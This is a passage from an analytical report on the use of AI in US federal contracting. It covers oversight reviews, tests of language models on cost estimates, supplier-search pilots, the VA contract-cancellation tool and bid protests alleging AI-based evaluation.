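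All four agencies agreed to collect such lessons and submit them to a shared collection that GSA manages. The recommendations cover AI acquisitions, but the agency created the abandoned market research tool itself, so it is unclear whether following them would have preserved any lessons from that tool.

Agencies also struggle to estimate what AI will cost. For the Army's combat vehicle, companies proposed license fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have totaled more than $500 million annually, and the Army rejected the proposal. This example is not evidence about the quality of estimates made by AI, but an agency that wants to automate its IGCEs would face the same uncertainty about what the tool will cost to run.

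In an earlier report, from July 2025, GAO examined generative AI at 12 agencies. It asked officials at all 12 about their difficulties and policies, and counted the generative AI uses reported in 11 of the agencies' inventories. Those uses rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

About 61 percent of the 282 uses were in a category called "mission-enabling," which combines procurement with finance, human resources, cybersecurity and other internal work. GAO did not report a separate figure for procurement. Of the 282 uses, 84 were in the initial stage and another 75 were being acquired or developed.

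GAO checked the inventories for missing and duplicate entries and judged them reliable enough for a general overview. It did not run the tools or check their output. Its evidence on errors comes from officials. Officials at five agencies said that generative AI can produce biased or false results. Defense and NASA officials added that some users do not understand how a system reaches its results and can be too certain of them. This is close to automation bias, but GAO did not measure how often it happened or whether it led to a wrong decision.

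### What inspectors general have reviewed

A search of GSA OIG's recent work found no audit of AI. GSA OIG's *Fiscal Year 2026 Audit Plan* lists 23 audits and other assignments, none with AI in its title or description. None of the ten documents the office posted on its audit page from August 27 to November 10, 2026, has AI in its title. The office's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* does not include AI among the ten management challenges for fiscal 2026. But an audit of another subject could contain a finding about AI, and the office issued a new audit plan for fiscal 2027 in September.

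GSA OIG reported in November 2023 that GSA lacked evidence for the savings it claimed from its robotic process automation program, which uses software to repeat fixed steps on a computer. It published a follow-up in June 2026. The audit covered automation rather than AI, but auditors could also check whether evidence supports the savings that GSA expects from the tools in its AI inventory.

The Defense Department's inspector general has looked at AI more directly. In 2024, DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's...* found that the Pentagon's central AI office was late in developing an implementation plan for the department's AI strategy and policy. ExecutiveGov reported that the auditors also wanted the office to decide which older AI guidance to drop and which to include in the new policy. The inspector general, which now uses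 the name Department of War, began a follow-up on AI recommendations on June 29, according to DoW OIG's *Project Announcement* (2026).

The DoD OIG's other AI reviews concern particular systems. DoD OIG (2026) published a joint evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had integrated Maven, which analyzes images to identify potential targets. DoD OIG (2025) announced an evaluation of AI in medical prescreening for military applicants. Another evaluation will cover the National Security Agency's use of AI in signals intelligence, according to Defense Daily's *DoD and NSA Inspectors General to Evaluate NSA Use of AI/ML*.

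The VA inspector general's review of chatbots is more relevant to contracting, even though it concerned health care. FedScoop reported that the auditors found VA had given clinical staff generative AI chat tools without proper oversight, which created risks for patients and limited VA's ability to monitor errors. One of the tools was Microsoft's Copilot Chat, a general-purpose chatbot. If contracting staff drafted documents using a chatbot with equally weak monitoring, their agency would also struggle to know how often the drafts were wrong.

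| Inspector general | What the review covers | Status | Was AI for acquisition in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA | Savings from robotic process automation | Follow-up published June 2026 | No, the subject was automation |
| Defense | Central AI office's services and governance | Published 2024 | Not as a separate subject |
| Defense | Maven image analysis | Published February 2026 | No |
| Defense | Medical prescreening | Announced 2025 | No |
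| Defense | Signals intelligence | Announced | No |
| Defense | Earlier AI recommendations | Began June 2026 | Depends on the recommendations |
| VA | Chat tools for clinical staff | Published 2026 | No, the subject was health care |
| SBA | AI governance and inventory | Published September 2026 | Only through agency-wide policy |

The table is not a complete list of AI reviews at Defense, VA or SBA, and it supports no conclusion about the inspectors general at DHS, the Treasury or NASA.

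Two audits in GSA OIG's 2026 plan could affect AI tools. One will check whether the TDR data on services match contractors' price lists and let staff evaluate prices meaningfully. Its findings would matter for LaborMatch IQ if GSA builds the tool on those data. The other will examine OneGov, GSA's program for buying software for the whole government, which includes deals for AI chatbots. It covers targets and claimed savings, so it would not show whether the chatbots answer accurately.

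GSA OIG also audits some companies' pricing information before award, while the contracting officer can still negotiate. Three of the larger preaward audits in the six months to March 2026 covered contracts with projected sales of more than $745 million and identified potential savings and recoveries of more than $242 million. The findings included overstated labor rates.

A preaward audit could catch an inflated offer even if a bad AI-drafted estimate made the price look low. But the 2026 plan listed only about 15 schedule contracts for these audits, out of the thousands of contracts GSA has, so a single help-desk order for $466,240 would be very unlikely to get one.

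Auditors doing ordinary contract audits may also find AI errors without recognizing them as such. GSA OIG, for example, planned to check whether one GSA buying office awards and manages its contracts according to the FAR. If auditors found the $95 rate in one of that office's files, they could report it as an unsupported price. Unless the file showed that a language model had drafted the estimate, they would probably attribute the mistake to the staff. The lack of AI findings in contract audits is therefore weak evidence that the tools are working well.

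GAO plans to monitor the government's use of AI and hire AI experts under its strategic plan for 2027 to 2032, according to *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* (Will, 2026). Those experts could help auditors test a model directly, but they would still need the agency's records to trace an error in a particular estimate.

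## Pilots and tests of AI for cost estimates and market research

The GAO and inspector general reviews did not measure how accurate AI-drafted cost estimates are. GAO's Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide, last revised in 2020, lists four characteristics of any reliable estimate: it is comprehensive, well documented, accurate and credible. GAO wrote the guide mainly for large programs, but the same criteria make sense for an estimate for a help desk.

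### GAO's four marks and an AI draft

A comprehensive estimate includes every cost to the government without double-counting. The help-desk draft covers four analysts' hours, but the requirement might also call for ticketing software or a month's handover from the old contractor. A language model may well leave these out if the user pastes in only a summary of the requirement, so the reviewer has to compare the draft with the full version.

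An analyst who had no part in a well-documented estimate can reproduce it from the file. For an AI draft, the file needs the source and date of the $62 rate, the assumptions about hours and the calculation. It should also contain the prompt, the documents given to the model, and the model's name and version.

GAO expects an accurate estimate to be arithmetically correct, unbiased, properly adjusted for inflation and based on what similar work has cost. Nobody can see bias in a single estimate. If a tool's estimates for 50 purchases were 10 percent too high on average, each one might still look reasonable.

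A credible estimate includes an account of how wrong it could be. The estimator varies the main assumptions, gives a range, checks the total by another method and compares it with an independent group's estimate. For the help desk, each extra dollar on the hourly rate adds $7,520, so a rate of $70 would add $60,160. An AI model can do these calculations in seconds, but it cannot provide an independent estimate if it works from the same documents as the original estimator.

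### Eight models and a missile program

A small search found no published tests of AI-written IGCEs, though agencies or vendors may have run tests without publishing them. The closest work it found is *Artificial Intelligence for Unbiased Acquisition Planning* (Last, 2026), a capstone project at the Naval Postgraduate School. Last, an Army captain, tested which of two existing estimates AI would adopt, rather than asking it to write one.

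The case was the Joint Common Missile, a real program to develop a missile for three types of helicopter and a fighter jet. The program office expected each missile to cost $108,000 to $120,000 and development to take 48 months. The Pentagon's independent cost office estimated $153,000 per missile and 72 to 144 months. The services chose to develop everything in a single step, and the program was canceled in 2004.

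Last gave eight language models the program's data from before that decision and told each to act as the program manager and choose a cost, a schedule and a strategy of a single step, two increments or three increments. Each model answered 30 times, in a new session each time. Last compared the 240 answers with those of 31 acquisition professionals who had taken the same survey for an earlier study.

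| Choice | 31 professionals | Seven models (210 runs) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program office's lower cost | 55% | 100% | 37% |
| Program office's 48-month schedule | 42% | 100% | 30% |
| Single-step development | 23% | 100% | 70% |

In total, the models took the lower cost in 221 of 240 runs, or 92 percent. Last also reports 56.7 percent for the professionals on both cost and schedule. That cannot be a share of 31 people, since 17 of 31 is 54.8 percent and 18 of 31 is 58.1 percent. The gap between people and models is wide on either set of figures.

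The survey listed reasons the models could give for their choices. Two of these cited the independent estimate, but the models almost never picked them and cited the program office's own documents instead. A reviewer who read only the models' reasons would have found them consistent and would not have learned that another estimate existed. Last scored the answers on a rubric based partly on GAO's guide. The seven uniform models got top marks for following the program's requirements and the lowest for analytical rigor.

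Those seven models came from five companies. An office that checked one of them against another would have received the same answer, so agreement between them didn't show that the answer was sound. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the exception, although its maker, Anthropic, also built one of the seven. An agency therefore can't assume that a test of one model applies to another from the same company.

Last suggests that the models gave too much weight to the program office's figures because more of the documents supported them. This is plausible, but those figures also came first, which could also explain the result. Last used the same documents in the same order in every run, so the test cannot separate the two explanations.

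The comparison with people is seriously flawed because the professionals had discussed the benefits of incremental development before taking the survey, and the models were given no similar preparation. That could explain much of the gap in strategy, though it is less obvious why it would affect the choice of cost. Some of the bias scores are also unreliable. For example, Last counts "optimism bias" in 231 runs, but the definition requires the 48-month schedule, which the models chose in only 219 runs.

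The services never finished the missile, so nobody knows what it would have cost, and the independent estimate may have been too high. Last measured which evidence the models used, not how accurate they were. The study also covers only one case, and AI companies replace their models often enough that the percentages may already be out of date.

The result still matters for an IGCE because the documents in a prompt could skew the estimate. An office might give a tool last year's contract, a wage survey and three documents that all repeat one vendor's quote. If the tool behaves like the seven models, it could adopt the quote without mentioning that it conflicts with the other evidence. Last recommends a structured format that forces AI to point out any difference from an independent estimate. This recommendation is sensible but untested, since every run used the same prompt.

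### Work by cost estimators

Cost estimators have written a good deal about AI, but the examples here are weak evidence of its accuracy. *Cognitive Assistant for Training Cost Estimators* (Chaspari, Salado and Selva, 2024) describes a project for the Pentagon's cost office. The assistant was meant to train people to estimate, so even a complete success would not show that AI can prepare an estimate itself. The project also predates current models.

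Burney (2025), in *MacGyvering Cost Estimating*, argues that one tool combining machine learning, language models and document retrieval would make estimating faster and more precise. Burney works for ProjStream, a vendor, and so has an interest in the claim. The proposed tool is mainly for contractors preparing large bids, especially for sole-source contracts, though Burney thinks it could help government estimators just as much.

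On a sole-source purchase, the contractor's and the government's tools might use the same public labor rates. The two totals could then agree but both be wrong, and there would be no competing offer to compare them against.

Estimators have begun to discuss such problems. *2026 Workshop Breakout Sessions*, from their professional association, ICEAA, lists a talk by Patrick Casey on hidden bias in AI and cost data. One of the talk's examples is a cost model trained on incomplete project data. The Joint Common Missile was canceled, so a database of finished programs would leave it out. A model trained on that database would learn nothing from programs that went badly enough to be canceled.

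### Homeland Security's supplier search

The best documented pilot in market research comes from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It began with the narrower task of searching records of bidders' past performance, which agencies check in a government database called CPARS before awarding larger contracts. FedScoop reported that CPARS held more than 1 million records on 60,000 contractors, and that even a filtered search often returned hundreds, which staff had to open one PDF at a time. DHS's Procurement Innovation Lab wanted software that could read a solicitation and find the most relevant records.

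Simpson, the lab's digital transformation lead, describes how the project grew:

| Date | Companies | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 9 | Prototypes of the past-performance search; seven companies had one working after four months |
| About a year later | 4 | Working software, developed with nine other agencies |
| October 2021 to January 2022 | 3 | Acquisition staff explain how and why they do market research |
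| From May 2022 | 3 | User tests of the new supplier search |
| September 2022 | 3 | Contracts of up to $9 million each, open to all agencies, and a few hundred licenses for DHS |

The first nine companies included Accenture and IBM, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS to Evaluate Capability of AI Prototypes to Gain Insights*. ExecutiveGov also reported that DHS allocated $50,000 for second-phase awards to develop the tools further and get them through security accreditation. One participant, CORMAC, used machine learning and language processing to rate how relevant a company's past projects were to the new requirement. Agencies would also be able to give more weight to criteria such as cost control, according to FedScoop.

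Simpson writes that the four working versions could accurately identify the most relevant records, but gives no accuracy figure. The lab could have measured accuracy by comparing the software's choices with those of experienced officers on some old solicitations. Without such a test, users might find a tool helpful even if it missed the only report of a serious failure.

During these trials, users repeatedly asked for the same kind of help with market research. This search is harder than a past-performance review, where the office already knows who has bid. More than 100,000 companies win federal contracts each year, and many others are registered to compete. The developers built tools that ranked suppliers by relevance and showed only the top of the list, which was 30 to 50 suppliers in some tools and more than 100 in others.

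The tools searched public databases of registrations and past awards and showed the record behind each match, according to Federal News Network's *Can AI make market research easier?* The lab had emphasized such explanations in its earlier work on past performance. Simpson said in GovCIO's *How Federal Agencies Are Using AI in Procurement* that users needed results they could understand and that responsibility should stay with the contracting office.

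Suitable firms that the tools missed would not appear in the displayed records, and Simpson gives no count of them. The user tests covered sign-in, search terms, the interface and the display of data, so they could help improve usability but could not establish whether the software found the right firms. At the end, all three companies felt they had solid first versions.

DHS surveyed 140 pilot participants before issuing the licenses to collect a baseline, and 52 replied. On average, they reported spending more than 80 hours a year finding capable suppliers and more than 55 hours finding contracts through which to hire them. More than 90 percent rated the quality of their manual research as satisfactory or good, with room for improvement. These figures are useful but rough, because they rely on people's recollections and staff who found market research a burden may have been more likely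 to answer.

The department planned to repeat the survey after six to nine months. Its procurement chief, Paul Courtney, said in Federal News Network's *RPA reducing the burden on DHS contracting officers* that the pilot would run through June to measure time saved and research quality. Courtney also told Defense Daily that the tools led to better market research and saved staff time. Simpson called the early reaction "positive." Both officials were speaking about their own program, and favorable user reactions do not measure time saved or research quality.

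A search found no published results from the second survey and no account of what became of the tools. The search did not cover all the department's records, and DHS may have shared its findings within the government. There is no basis for assuming that DHS was the unnamed agency that gave up a market research tool because of its cost. The software also predates today's language models, so even excellent results would be little guide to how well a chatbot used for market research in 2026 would perform.

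### A randomized trial of supplier lists

The strongest test of automated market research did not involve AI, as far as the published description shows. GSA's evaluation unit and the Small Business Administration (SBA) tested whether ready-made supplier lists would lead to more contracts for SBA-certified small businesses. They built the lists by combining industry codes with product and service codes. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Automating market research did not increase federal contracts to small businesses* describes the trial, which ran from July 2024 to January 2025.

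The evaluators randomly divided contracting officers who had recently posted an opportunity into three groups. The first group received no email, the second received an email encouraging them to consider certified small businesses, and the third received the same encouragement with a link to a list of firms. Certified firms won 4.9 percent of the opportunities in the first group, 3.9 percent in the second and 6.5 percent in the third.

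The 1.6-point difference between the lists and no email was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The confidence interval ran from a drop of about 1 point to a rise of about 4, so the evaluators could rule out a large benefit but not a moderate one. They could match only about half of the opportunities to a later award or posting.

Recipients opened only 4.5 percent of the links to the lists. If the lists could affect only recipients who opened a link, a 1.6-point rise overall would require a rise of about 35 points among them, which is hard to believe. The calculation is not exact, because some people found the pages through web searches, but it suggests that much of the difference was chance. The evaluators also think that many emails arrived after officers had already decided whether to use a small business.

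The trial is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the lists. It is better evidence that a supplier search has little effect if officers receive the results late and by email, which could be true even of a perfect list from an AI tool.

### Reported time savings at the Pentagon

The largest reported time saving is still in Novak's case of the 75 industry responses, where the time fell from several weeks to less than a day. The "several weeks" is an estimate from past practice, and Novak does not mention a second team doing the same job by hand for comparison.

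Novak also describes two cases without giving figures. In one, a tool combined responses, meeting notes and experts' comments, and flagged draft requirements that industry considered unusual. In the other, a tool mapped an industry and separated marketing claims from proven experience. Separating the two would be very valuable in market research, but Novak writes elsewhere in the paper that AI systems have no inherent awareness of the gap between what vendors claim and what they have delivered. Someone would have to check the tool's classifications against performance records to know how accurate they were.

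Expert opinion is unsettled. In an earlier paper, *Accelerating the Future*, Novak, Bouffard and Miles (2025) rated how much human oversight AI would need in each acquisition task. They rated market research "Low" and fair and reasonable price determinations "High." They also rated negotiation "Low," although their description of it includes support for price determinations. They called the ratings initial estimates that needed validation. A year later, Novak counted market research among the potentially riskiest uses.

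The 2025 paper also cites measured results from a 2023 experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which people using generative AI finished controlled writing tasks in 40 percent less time and the quality of their work rose by 18 percent. The experiment used older models. It also tested only writing, and drafting a market research report faster does not necessarily mean finding the right suppliers.

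### How to run a sound pilot

An agency could test an estimating tool on purchases it has already made. For example, it might take 60 completed help-desk and similar contracts, hide the prices, and have the tool and an experienced estimator work separately from the same documents. The basic measure for each purchase is:

percentage error = 100 × (estimate − actual price) ÷ actual price

The average of these errors measures bias, and the average of their sizes, ignoring plus and minus signs, measures the typical miss. If one estimate is 20 percent too high and another is 20 percent too low, the average error is zero but the typical miss is 20 percent. If the help desk had cost exactly $466,240, the error for the draft with the $95 rate would be +53 percent. The important comparison is with the estimator's errors on the same purchases, because people make mistakes too.

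The model must not have access to the prices it is asked to estimate. Award amounts are often public, so a model with web access could look them up, and older ones may be in its training data. The safest test uses recent purchases and blocks web searches. The agency should also favor contracts that drew several offers, because their prices are less likely to be inflated, and matching an inflated price doesn't show that a tool's estimate is sound.

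To check sources, reviewers would separately take a random sample of the rates in the drafts, look up the source for each, and record whether it exists, gives that figure and describes the same job. The sample has to be reasonably large. If reviewers check 30 rates and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10 percent (at 95 percent confidence). If they check 100 and find none, that upper limit falls to about 3 percent.

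For market research, staff and the tool would search for suppliers independently. Suppose the tool finds 25 suitable firms, staff find 20, and 15 appear on both lists. Together they found 30, so the tool missed at least five and the staff at least ten. Both may have missed the same newcomers, especially if they searched the same databases. The agency could look for such firms by asking industry specialists and checking which other companies later submitted credible bids.

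To measure the tool's effect on staff time, the agency should randomly assign purchases to the tool or the usual method, and count the hours staff spend checking and correcting the output. Novak recommends recording baselines before deployment and tracking both speed and results such as competition rates. Tracking both is useful because a quicker search that attracts fewer bidders could easily raise prices by more than the value of the staff time it saves.

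Finally, the agency should save the tool's first draft and log every correction with the reason for it. The log covers only the errors reviewers noticed. If they corrected eight wrong rates and a second person who rechecked every draft found four more, the reviewers caught eight of 12. Experiments on human reviewers use the same kind of count. The log should also include any correct figures reviewers changed to wrong ones. When the vendor updates the model, the agency can run the same purchases through it again and compare the errors.

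## Errors found by journalists, agency officials and bid protests

The most detailed public account of AI mistakes in federal contracting is a June 2025 investigation by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica. It examined an AI tool that picked out contracts for the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to consider canceling.

### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, wrote the tool for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. Lavingia used AI to help write the code and finished the first version on the second day of the job. A presidential order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and VA had at least 76,000.

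The tool did not estimate costs or search for suppliers. But it had to find the dollar value in a contract, as a tool that builds a price history would. According to ProPublica's analysis of the prompts, it worked like this:

1. The script cut off each document after 10,000 characters.
2. An OpenAI language model extracted the contract number, the total value and other details from that opening text.
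3. In a second pass over the same text, the model labeled the contract "munchable," meaning cancelable, or not, and gave a reason.
4. Lavingia put the munchable contracts at the top of a list and gave it to VA employees.

At six characters a word, including spaces, 10,000 characters is about 1,700 words, fewer than the roughly 2,500 ProPublica reported. Either way, the model received only the first few pages, which contain little more than summary information. Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI's models could accept more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia said that VA had a contract only for an older model.

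The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The script sometimes gave the model an outdated version of the contract, and the model sometimes picked an unrelated number from the page. The correct values were available in USASpending, a public database. A single $34 million contract would not look odd at a department of VA's size, but sorting the list by value would have shown the same figure about 1,100 times.

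The labels had a different problem, which was that the prompt did not explain how VA operates or which contracts the law requires. It told the model only to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to flag work that VA could easily do itself. The model flagged internet service for VA offices because it was "multiple layers removed" from clinical care. It also flagged a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, after filling in every field as "not found" and assuming that the work was administrative. A supplier search with the same default would exclude a company because its record was blank.

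The prompt also mentioned reasonable prices but included no prices for comparison. Waldo Jaquith, who oversaw technology contracting at the Treasury Department under President Obama, saw no way for a language model to judge whether prices are reasonable without a lot of specialized training.

Someone had revised the prompt after earlier mistakes, but ProPublica found that the revisions addressed only contracts the tool had failed to flag, not those it had flagged wrongly. The revisions therefore pushed the tool toward more cancellations.

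Lavingia acknowledged mistakes but said VA staff later corrected the values and nobody canceled a contract "without human review." VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the review a "commonsense precedent" and said agency contracting experts and senior staff had reviewed each decision several times. VA employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. In an earlier round of cuts, before Lavingia arrived, some employees had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one internal email limited their defense to 255 characters. It is not known whether the people who reviewed the AI's list had more time.

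VA officials do not seem to have simply accepted the AI tool's list. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, while VA said it had canceled nearly 600 in total. ProPublica found at least two dozen canceled contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device for cancer research. This overlap does not prove that the flags caused the cancellations, and ProPublica did not calculate what share of the flags were wrong.

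ProPublica reported that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations. It is unclear whether the office did so, and its 2026 report on chat tools for clinical staff covered a different subject. ProPublica also reported that Democrats on the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee later counted 655 canceled contracts, dozens more than VA had listed. An investigator would need a complete list of canceled contracts, with the reviewer and reason for each decision, to find out how many of the tool's errors VA's staff missed.

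ProPublica could trace the errors because it had more material than outsiders usually get. A source provided the code and the flagged contracts, and Lavingia had posted a version of the script online.

### AI-written replies to market research

AI-written responses from companies can also spoil market research. In October 2026, Anil Chaudhry, a senior adviser on AI at the Department of Transportation, said that requests for information or proposals used to draw "maybe 10" responses and now drew 500, because "everybody puts it in a chatbot and sends it to us." Wilkinson (2026), in *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies*, reported the remarks and found several vendors selling software that drafts such replies. Chaudhry's numbers are one official's impression, and nobody has published a count across agencies.

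A large number of replies is not bad in itself. Jeffrey Koses, a senior GSA procurement executive, said at an event covered by MeriTalk that AI lowers the cost of writing proposals and widens the pool of bidders. Some of the new replies may come from small firms that could do the work but lacked the staff to write replies. However, a well-written reply no longer shows that a company put some effort into answering the request.

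This can introduce errors into a supplier analysis even if the agency's own software makes none. Suppose the help-desk office uses a tool to turn the replies into a table, and the tool copies every claim correctly. If a chatbot wrote in one reply that the company has 40 certified analysts when it has four, the table will list 40 and accurately cite the reply. A reviewer who checks the table against the replies will find no error.

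A large number of replies also makes screening harder. Suppose a reviewer correctly accepts 90 percent of capable firms and wrongly accepts 10 percent of the others. With 10 replies, six of them from capable firms, the reviewer would accept about six firms, and 93 percent of those accepted would be capable. With 500 replies, 20 of them from capable firms, the same reviewer would accept 18 capable firms and 48 others, so only 27 percent of those accepted would be capable. An agency might then reserve the competition for small businesses based on replies from firms that cannot perform the contract.

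Price quotes could be distorted in a similar way. If 100 companies ask the same chatbot for a help-desk analyst's hourly rate and all quote its answer of $95, the agency would receive what look like 100 independent quotes. An estimator would reasonably trust them more than a single wage survey showing $62, even though they all came from one source.

Reading 500 replies at 20 minutes each would take about 167 hours, so agencies have a strong reason to use AI to summarize them. Chaudhry said teams across the government were working on the problem. In a request for information, Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked companies how it could tell "genuine, demonstrated hands-on capability" from AI-generated text. Koses said GSA is rethinking its solicitations, evaluation methods and timelines. He does not want contracts to depend on "who can write the best prompt."

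None of these agencies has published results. Live demonstrations would probably help, because a company could not use a chatbot to staff a help desk for an afternoon, but an agency could not hold 500 demonstrations. Checking claims against records of past contracts takes less work, but it favors companies that already work for the government.

### How a bid protest works

A bid protest can force an agency to show its files to a challenger. A losing bidder can protest to GAO or the US Court of Federal Claims, and it can go to the court after losing at GAO.

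Only a company with a direct economic interest in the contract may file a bid protest, so a taxpayer who thinks the government paid too much cannot. In *KE System Services, Inc* (2025), GAO did not consider a company's complaints about the winner because the Army had found the company technically unacceptable and the company did not contest this finding. The court applied a similar rule to United Defense, which wanted to challenge an Army intelligence contract worth about $100 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Army Intelligence Contract Protest Rejected for a Lack of Harm* (2026).

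When a company files a bid protest at GAO, the contracting agency must respond with a report that answers the allegations and includes the relevant documents. In a protest by TRAX International, a defense contractor, these included the solicitation, both companies' proposals, the evaluation of their past work and the written award decision. Much of this material is confidential, so a protective order usually allows only the companies' outside lawyers to see it.

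GAO checks whether the evaluation was reasonable and consistent with the law and the solicitation's criteria, but does not rescore the proposals. The protester must also show competitive prejudice, meaning that it would have had a substantial chance of winning without the error. The Court of Federal Claims asks whether the decision was arbitrary or capricious, and it too can overlook mistakes that made no difference. In a case against the Defense Intelligence Agency, the court found miscalculations in the price evaluation but held them immaterial, according to PubKGroup's *COFC Found Miscalculations in the Price Evaluation*.

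Protesters sometimes win on price. Law360's *Air Force Must Redo Price Analysis In Construction Contract* reports that in October 2026 the court ordered the Air Force to analyze prices again for a worldwide construction program. Other protests concern price realism analysis, which checks whether a price is too low for the company to do the work. In an earlier case brought by DigiFlight, described by PubKGroup, the court found that the Army had offered little more than conclusory statements to show that the winner's price was realistic. Losing bidders have good reason to argue that a cheaper rival's price is too low, but they seldom have reason to complain that the government's estimate was too generous to all bidders.

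### Why a bad estimate or supplier search rarely surfaces

The wrong $95 rate in the help-desk estimate would do the most damage if only one company bid, because that company would be happy with the inflated price and there would be no losing bidder to protest.

When several companies bid, the agency usually hides its estimate from them, and the estimate matters less. A protest by Salient CRGT, an information technology contractor, illustrates this. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) had prepared an IGCE of $523.7 million and 917,282 labor hours for cloud services, but left the hours out of the solicitation. According to GAO's *Salient CRGT, Inc* (2026), the companies proposed between 219,976 and 1,056,976 hours, and the average was 29 percent below the government's figure.

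Salient argued that the winner, Omni Fed, had offered far too few hours. GAO found it reasonable for the agency to compare the companies' hours, since comparing offers is a preferred technique in price analysis. The gap does not prove that the IGCE was wrong, because companies could choose their own mix of staff. Even if the IGCE had been wrong, for instance because a language model had doubled the hours, the protest would probably have ended the same way.

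Protests that directly challenge an estimate are also hard to win. When MacAulay-Brown challenged an Army IGCE, GAO accepted the Army's explanation that it had reduced the scope of the work and expected competition to lower prices, according to PubKGroup.

Flaws in a supplier search are even less likely to become public. A company that the search missed may not know about the purchase, and if it does, it still needs standing to protest. Hydraulics International challenged an Army decision to buy ground equipment for aircraft from one supplier without competition. GAO had found it reasonable for the Army to conclude that only this supplier could meet its needs without substantial duplication of cost, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Gets Court to Toss Hydraulics’ Aircraft Power Unit Protest* (2025). The court sharply criticized the Army's market research but dismissed the case because Hydraulics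 lacked standing, the law firm Pillsbury wrote. Neither account mentions AI, but Hydraulics would also have lacked standing if an AI tool had produced the same poor research.

### Protests that alleged AI evaluation

A search found two cases in which a protester accused an agency of using AI to evaluate proposals, but none about prices or estimates set by AI.

Salient protested after DCSA chose Omni Fed's $472 million offer over Salient's $550 million offer and gave Salient its lowest rating on two technical factors. Salient alleged that the agency had relied on AI instead of its own evaluators. DCSA replied that "human evaluators" had assessed the offers. Salient did not address this reply in its later comments, so GAO treated the allegation as abandoned and dismissed it in January 2026.

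GAO therefore never decided whether DCSA had used AI, or whether doing so would have broken any rule. The agency's answer leaves some doubt, because people who worked from AI summaries would also be human evaluators. GAO denied the rest of the protest, reasoning that even with the highest technical ratings, Salient would only have matched Omni Fed on quality at a much higher price.

In the other case, TRAX lost a contract to support testing at the Army's White Sands Missile Range. The Army paid $29.4 million more than TRAX's price of $420.0 million for a proposal from Southwest Range Services that it considered better. The evaluators had cited as a weakness TRAX's plan to "mirror" the range's organization when it reassigned existing staff. TRAX said its proposal used the word only once, in a different section.

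The Army admitted that the weakness was a mistake but called it a "harmless error." GAO agreed in *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) that it had not affected the result, because the official who chose the winner had relied on Southwest Range's strengths and did not mention the weakness when explaining why its proposal was better. GAO denied the protest in May, in a decision that does not mention AI.

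TRAX then sued in the Court of Federal Claims in late July. In its complaint, TRAX called the weakness a "classic AI hallucination, with made-up references" that nobody on the evaluation board had checked, according to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026). The Army declined to comment on the lawsuit. A search found no ruling.

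The Army has said that the official who made the decision did not use AI. According to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency*, TRAX says the Army "refused to say" whether the evaluation board did. TRAX also says the official simply adopted the board's findings. If an AI tool wrote those findings, the official's independent judgment may have rested on text that no one had compared with the proposals.

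There is little public evidence that AI caused the mistake. A tired evaluator could also have taken the word "mirror" from one section and applied it to another. TRAX also suggests that the Army's tool may have produced some of Southwest Range's strengths. GAO found support for several of these in the company's proposal, so it is less likely that a tool invented them. A tool could still have overlooked similar strengths in TRAX's proposal.

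If the case survives a motion to dismiss, TRAX may be able to demand records of the Army's AI use. Ira Rushing, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, told Federal News Network that an agency would have to prove that a person had meaningfully reviewed the AI's output, and that poorly documented review would look arbitrary. A search found no court that has adopted that view in a case about AI evaluation.

GAO has also considered a protest by TechGlobal that involved AI, but the AI tool was part of the winning company's offer, not the agency's evaluation.

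### Missing records of AI output

Some agencies now tell bidders in advance that they may use AI. A 2026 US Special Operations Command solicitation lists the possible uses as summarizing proposals, checking compliance and highlighting possible strengths, weaknesses and risks. It reserves all final judgments for government staff. But it describes the AI as an "output-only system" whose reports are not saved, according to *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*, an article by Burr & Forman, a law firm that advises contractors.

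The agency must still document its own decision. But if an evaluator copies an invented weakness into the official report and the AI's draft isn't kept, the mistake will look human in the file. The bidder's lawyers could prove the weakness was wrong by comparing it with the proposal, as TRAX did, but they couldn't prove where it came from. If the tool fails to mention a real strength, the file may contain no sign of an error. The same would be true of a compliance checker like GSA's CALI if the agency kept only the team's final results.

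David Timm, another lawyer at Burr & Forman, wrote in a Washington Technology op-ed that few civilian agencies report AI in bid evaluation as high-impact, which makes misuse harder to prove. The firm advises losing bidders to ask about AI in their debriefings, the explanations agencies give after an award. The National Law Review noted that a debriefing may be the first sign that evaluators used AI.

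In PubKGroup's *The Government Is Evaluating Bids with LLMs*, lawyers expect that the first AI protest to succeed will do so because the agency failed to document its award decision. They warn that saving a model's written "reasoning" would not be enough, since it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Their prediction fits how companies win ordinary protests. In January 2026, GAO upheld a challenge to a Defense Intelligence Agency award because of inadequate documentation and unequal evaluation (SmallGovCon, *GAO Sustains Protest Due to Agency’s Inadequate Documentation and Unequal Evaluation*). Owen (2026), a former GAO hearing officer, wrote that it was the only decision that month in which GAO sided with a protester.

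### Why the known cases give no error rate

Every case here became public because someone noticed a mistake and had enough evidence to pursue it. The number of such cases depends on much more than how often AI is wrong:

known cases = uses × share with an error × share of errors noticed × share of those that someone can prove

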